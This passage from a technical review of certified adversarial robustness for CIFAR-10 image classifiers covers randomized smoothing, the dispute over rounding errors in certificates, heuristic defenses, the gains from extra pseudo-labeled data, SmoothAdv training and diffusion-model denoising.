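In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) consider this amount of computation and the merely probabilistic guarantees serious obstacles to using smoothing in practice. Some certification methods have neither drawback. For example, Brau and colleagues describe networks designed with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change, which provide a certificate in a single pass without sampling.

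The certified region is also small. Brightening a whole image by three levels out of 255 moves it outside the radius of 0.435, although hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Even inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to prevent the classifier from answering without making the certificate false, because the certificate covers the exact vote, not an estimate of it from samples. For an image with a true vote share of 95.9%, just enough for a radius of 0.435, a change of length 0.43 could, in the worst case, reduce the share to about 50.8%. The class would still have a majority, but 10,000 samples would usually be too few to confirm it, and the procedure would abstain.

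Finally, Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The 63.8% figure includes only correct predictions, which can be identified because the test images have labels. Images in deployment have no labels, and a confidently misclassified image can also get a large certified radius.

### The dispute over rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) argued that rounding can invalidate several kinds of certificate, and they reported violations of smoothing certificates too. They attacked a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. At the highest noise level they tried, they reported successful attacks inside the certified radius for 21.11% of certified images with 100 noisy copies per image,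 and for 4.79% with 10,000.

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack by Jin and colleagues and suggested that its reported success might be due to chance. Jin and colleagues appear to have counted a success whenever the majority among the sampled copies changed, without checking that the difference was too large to be due to chance. They also tried 1,000 altered versions of each image, which made chance successes more likely.

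The results Jin and colleagues reported fit this explanation fairly well. Rounding errors shouldn't become less common with more samples, but the reported violations did. At the lowest noise level, with 10,000 copies, they found one violation among 2,115 certified images, while the permitted error rate of 0.1% would allow about two. They list as a limitation that they did not study how their success rate relates to that error rate.

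Voráček and Hein nevertheless agreed that the standard procedure is unsound, and proved it by building classifiers that exploit it. Rounding leaves traces of the original pixel values in a noisy copy, and a classifier built to detect those traces can behave differently around chosen images. One such classifier obtained certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warned that a dishonest company could use this to fake robustness on a test set it knew in advance.

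Their remedy rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid and draws the rounded noise directly from random integers, so its distribution is known almost exactly. When the same noise is reused for every image, this takes 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. On the three networks from Salman and colleagues with $\sigma=0.25$, certified accuracy under the two procedures never differed by more than 0.4 points, or two images in 500. Nobody designed RST-stab to exploit rounding, so its certified accuracy of 63.8% would probably change very little under the sound procedure.

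### The case for heuristic defenses

For many uses, RST-adv is still the more attractive model. On clean images, it is 6.7 points less accurate than the undefended network trained on the same images, while RST-stab is 15.7 points less accurate. RST-adv also needs only one network evaluation per image. It withstood AutoAttack on almost 60% of the test images when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to eight levels, and RST-stab offers no guarantee against changes that large.

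Its loss of clean accuracy is typical. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 heuristic CIFAR-10 defenses at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024, with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The defenses averaged 87.5% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points lower than the undefended networks.

Heuristic defenses have also improved a great deal. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that supplied the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison, scores defenses with AutoAttack and records any lower score from a stronger attack. It lists RST-adv at 59.53%, unchanged from the 2020 re-test. The leading entry, from 2024, reaches 73.71% at the same radius with 93.68% clean accuracy. It uses a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images.

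The runner-up, MeanSparse, shows that heuristic scores are provisional. It adds an operation to the leading network that filters the network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack, this seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the added operation then reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. In July 2026, Bunzel still named MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

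## Extra data in certified training, 2019 to 2026

The 500,000 extra images added 5.2 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.435. Carmon and colleagues varied the number of images, their relevance and the number of labels to see what the gain depended on. Other groups then combined the images with stronger training methods. By 2022, a method that used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had matched the 2019 result.

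### How many images, and which ones

To test the effect of quantity, Carmon and colleagues repeated the training with random subsets of 40,000, 100,000 and 240,000 extra images. Certified accuracy rose with each increase, but with diminishing returns. The first 100,000 images gave about half the gain of the full 500,000.

Carmon and colleagues didn't try a larger set because Tiny Images contains few other pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, and adding more would have made the set less relevant. They guessed that the benefit levels off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, but they hadn't tuned the training carefully at each size and warned against extrapolating.

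Certified accuracy depended heavily on the relevance of the extra images. Carmon and colleagues kept the number of extra images at 500,000 but replaced some of the selected ones with random pictures from the collection. The pseudo-labeling network can assign only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it must label a picture of a building as an airplane, a truck or another of those classes. When 20% or less of the images came from the selected set, certified accuracy was lower than with no extra images. Having half of them relevant still gave a clear gain, and with about 80% the result was close to that of the full selected set. They ran this test on a smaller network, so the thresholds may differ for RST-stab. Adversarial training was less sensitive, and even completely irrelevant images did not harm it.

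In the Gaussian model from the theoretical half of their work, self-training needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabeled examples if only a share $\alpha$ of them is relevant. That is about 1.6 times as many when 80% are relevant, 4 times when half are, and 25 times when 20% are. Self-training in this model averages the examples, and irrelevant ones reduce the signal by a factor of $\alpha$ while adding as much noise as relevant ones. The noise in an average of $n$ examples shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ must grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$ to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio.

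### Inputs and labels

Carmon and colleagues also tried keeping only 2,000 to 32,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They trained the pseudo-labeling network on the labeled images alone and moved the remaining CIFAR-10 images into the unlabeled set. The total number of images stayed the same, so only the quality of the pseudo-labels changed. With 8,000 labels, certified accuracy was about as good as that of Baseline-stab, which had all 50,000 labels but no extra images. The test somewhat favors self-training, because the classifier that selected the extra images was trained on all 50,000 labels.

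Carmon and colleagues ran a cleaner test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. It has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000 easier ones. Both sets are labeled, so the team could train on the extra images with their true labels, or hide those labels and use pseudo-labels. They used stability training with $\sigma=0.25$ in every case.

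| Certified accuracy on SVHN (%) at $\ell_2$ radius | 0 | 0.22 | 0.435 | 0.555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core set only | 90.1 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Core set plus extra images with pseudo-labels | 93.2 | 84.5 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| Core set plus extra images with true labels | 93.6 | 84.9 | 70.0 | 59.8 |

At radius 0.435, the extra images raised certified accuracy by 5.0 points with true labels and 4.7 with pseudo-labels, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

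In ordinary training, pseudo-labels helped much less than true labels. A network trained without noise on the core set classified 96.6% of the test images correctly. Adding the extra images raised this to 98.2% with true labels but only to 97.1% with pseudo-labels, less than a third of the gain. A likely reason is that pseudo-labels can't correct the mistakes of the network that produced them, and those mistakes are most of what ordinary training has left to fix. In certified training, by contrast, the network can already classify most images correctly but doesn't do so reliably under noise. An image with a correct pseudo-label is as useful for improving that reliability as one labeled by hand.

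SVHN is a favorable case, though, because all of the extra images show digits and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The results were also not a record, since interval bound propagation had already certified 62.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01, which the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.555 covers.

### SmoothAdv

In June 2019, Salman and colleagues introduced a stronger way to train the base classifier, called SmoothAdv. It applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier instead of to the network alone. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, it searches for the altered image within distance $\rho$ that most reduces the average probability of the right class under noise:

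$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\rho}\Big(-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[p_\theta(y\mid x'+\varepsilon)\big]\Big).$$

The network then trains on noisy copies of $\hat{x}$. In practice, the search takes 2 to 10 gradient steps and estimates the average from 1 to 8 noisy copies.

It matters whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging over the noisy copies. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 90% on one noisy copy and 10% on another. The average is 50%, and its loss is $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$. If an attacker pushes the second copy down to 1%, this loss rises only to 0.79, which is reasonable because that copy was already voting for the wrong class. If we averaged the losses of the two copies instead, the same change would raise the result from 1.20 to 2.36. An attack that maximizes this average can therefore make progress on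 copies that already vote for the wrong class, without changing any votes. Cohen and colleagues had tried such an attack and found it ineffective.

SmoothAdv uses adversarial examples to train a network that gets larger certified radii, but the certificate still comes from CERTIFY. Salman and colleagues kept the 110-layer network of Cohen and colleagues and trained it with many combinations of settings. They also tried two kinds of outside data, meaning anything beyond the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. One was the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images from Carmon and colleagues. The other was a small-format version of ImageNet, on which they trained the network before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius.

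| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) at $\ell_2$ radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| SmoothAdv, no outside data | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| SmoothAdv with 500,000 images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv with ImageNet pre-training | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 | 30 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv with both | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 29 | 18 |

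Changing the training method raised certified accuracy more than adding outside data did at every radius. The 500,000 images added 7 points at radius 0.25, 5 at 0.5, 2 at 1.0, and almost nothing beyond that. ImageNet pre-training gave nearly the same gains, and using both gave little more than using one. The two sources seem to provide much the same benefit, although ImageNet has human labels and the 500,000 images don't.

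These figures probably understate what the images contributed. The runs with the 500,000 images estimated the attack from a single noisy copy, while the runs without outside data used up to eight, and using more copies tends to raise certified accuracy. Among the networks that Salman and colleagues trained with a single copy and no outside data, using 2, 4, 6 or 10 attack steps, the best certified 69% at radius 0.25, 54% at 0.5 and 35% at 1.0. Compared with these results, the images added 11, 9 and 5 points, so the gain still shrinks as the radius grows, but less sharply.

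Salman and colleagues also reported 68.2% certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255, compared with 63.8% for RST-stab. The 68.2% is the best result among all their networks, including those trained with outside data, so it doesn't show that SmoothAdv beat RST-stab without extra images. Linear interpolation between the scores at radii 0.25 and 0.5 puts accuracy at 0.435 at roughly 62% without outside data and 67% with the 500,000 images, so the 68.2% very probably came from a network trained with outside data. By the same estimate, SmoothAdv without outside data was already close to RST-stab.

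Extra images also helped with another kind of certificate. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) certified CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of limited $\ell_1$ size (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values), using stability training and uniform instead of Gaussian noise. Adding pseudo-labeled images raised certified accuracy from 70% to 74% at $\ell_1$ radius 0.5 and from 60% to 63% at radius 1.0. At radii from 1.5 to 3.5, accuracy changed by at most a point in either direction, but at 4.0 the gain was again 3 points. ImageNet pre-training again gave similar results.

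Their work is also relevant to the conflicting results about stability training. Without outside data, stability training made no difference at $\ell_1$ radius 0.5 but raised certified accuracy from 18% to 28% at radius 4.0. This is another large gain at a large radius, although with a different kind of noise.

### Denoising with a diffusion model

Certified training teaches one network both to cope with noise and to recognize objects. These jobs can also be split between a network that removes the noise and an ordinary classifier that labels the result. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it holds for the pair. A 2020 version of this idea used denoisers trained for the purpose and certified only 56% at radius 0.25. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator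 that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures.

The two methods scale their noise differently. Smoothing adds noise to the full image, giving $x+\sigma z$ with $z$ standard Gaussian noise. A diffusion model at step $t$ expects a dimmed image, $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$. Multiplying the smoothed image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ makes the two match, provided that

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

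For a given $\sigma$, Carlini and colleagues look up the matching step, rescale the noisy image, run the denoiser once and classify the output. CERTIFY then counts the votes as usual.

An image generator normally runs its denoiser many times, adding a little noise after each step. This makes sharper pictures, but it also adds detail that wasn't in the original and can turn the object into something else. A single pass gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original, and ordinary classifiers are more accurate on it.

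Training on a wide range of noise levels also seems to make diffusion models better denoisers. At a noise level of 0.5, an ordinary classifier was right on 72.3% of images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level.

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 and paired it with each of two classifiers. One, a Wide ResNet 28-10 (the same design as RST-stab), was also trained only on CIFAR-10. The other, a vision transformer, which is a newer and larger design, was trained on a large version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. They tested each classifier with and without fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 training images that had been noised and denoised.

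| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) at $\ell_2$ radius | Outside data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | none | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 500,000 images | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion and Wide ResNet | none | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion and Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | none | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion and transformer | ImageNet | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
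| Diffusion and transformer, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

The SmoothAdv scores at radius 0.25 are lower here than in the previous table (74.9% instead of 80% with the extra images) because Carlini and colleagues compared all methods only at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Salman and colleagues had also trained networks with noise of 0.12, which works best at small radii. At the three higher noise levels, the fine-tuned transformer leads SmoothAdv by 4.4 points at radius 0.25, but it doesn't beat the 80% that SmoothAdv reached with less noise. These results don't show how the diffusion method would do at 0.12.

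At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv with the extra images is ahead by 4.1 points. Larger radii need more noise, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model then starts to fill in features of the wrong class. A different multi-step method that adds no fresh noise may help. At $\sigma=1.0$, it raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. But it takes 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy, and Carlini and colleagues reported no certificates for it.

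### Catching up without outside data

The fine-tuned Wide ResNet is the most useful comparison with the 2019 work. It certifies 63.8% at radius 0.5, so it must certify at least 63.8% at the smaller radius of 0.435, where RST-stab reached 63.8% with 500,000 extra images. The diffusion method therefore matched or beat RST-stab with a classifier of the same design and no outside data. However, it needed a second network with 50 million parameters and used 100,000 noisy copies per image instead of 10,000, though the extra sampling makes only a small difference at this radius.

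Outside data still helped a little at small radii. Switching from the fine-tuned Wide ResNet to the fine-tuned transformer added 2.6 points at radius 0.25 and 1.7 at 0.5, but lost about a point at both 0.75 and 1.0. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the transformer is also a different and larger network.

At larger radii, other methods had also matched the results obtained with extra data. Carlini and colleagues list two that combine several smoothed networks and use no outside data. One by Horváth and colleagues certified 52.4% at radius 0.75, compared with 51.9% for SmoothAdv with the 500,000 images. One by Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the $\ell_1$ certificates) certified 39.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 39.6% for SmoothAdv with the same images. These methods might gain from extra images too, but those figures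 don't test that.

Using pretrained models saves training but makes certification slower. The diffusion model and transformer together process 825 noisy copies per second on one A100 graphics card. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, so the CIFAR-10 test set takes about two weeks at a single noise level.

The Lipschitz-bounded networks that Brau and colleagues reviewed in 2026 don't have this drawback, but they can't be built from an existing classifier in the same way. Their certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its scores can change. The usual way to bound that constant is to multiply the limits of all the layers, which for an ordinary pretrained network gives a huge number and a radius near zero. Designers therefore have to build the limit into the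 network and train the network for large gaps.

Transformers are a particular problem because standard attention layers have no such limit. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing needs only the classifier's votes, so it can use a pretrained transformer without changes to the model's design.
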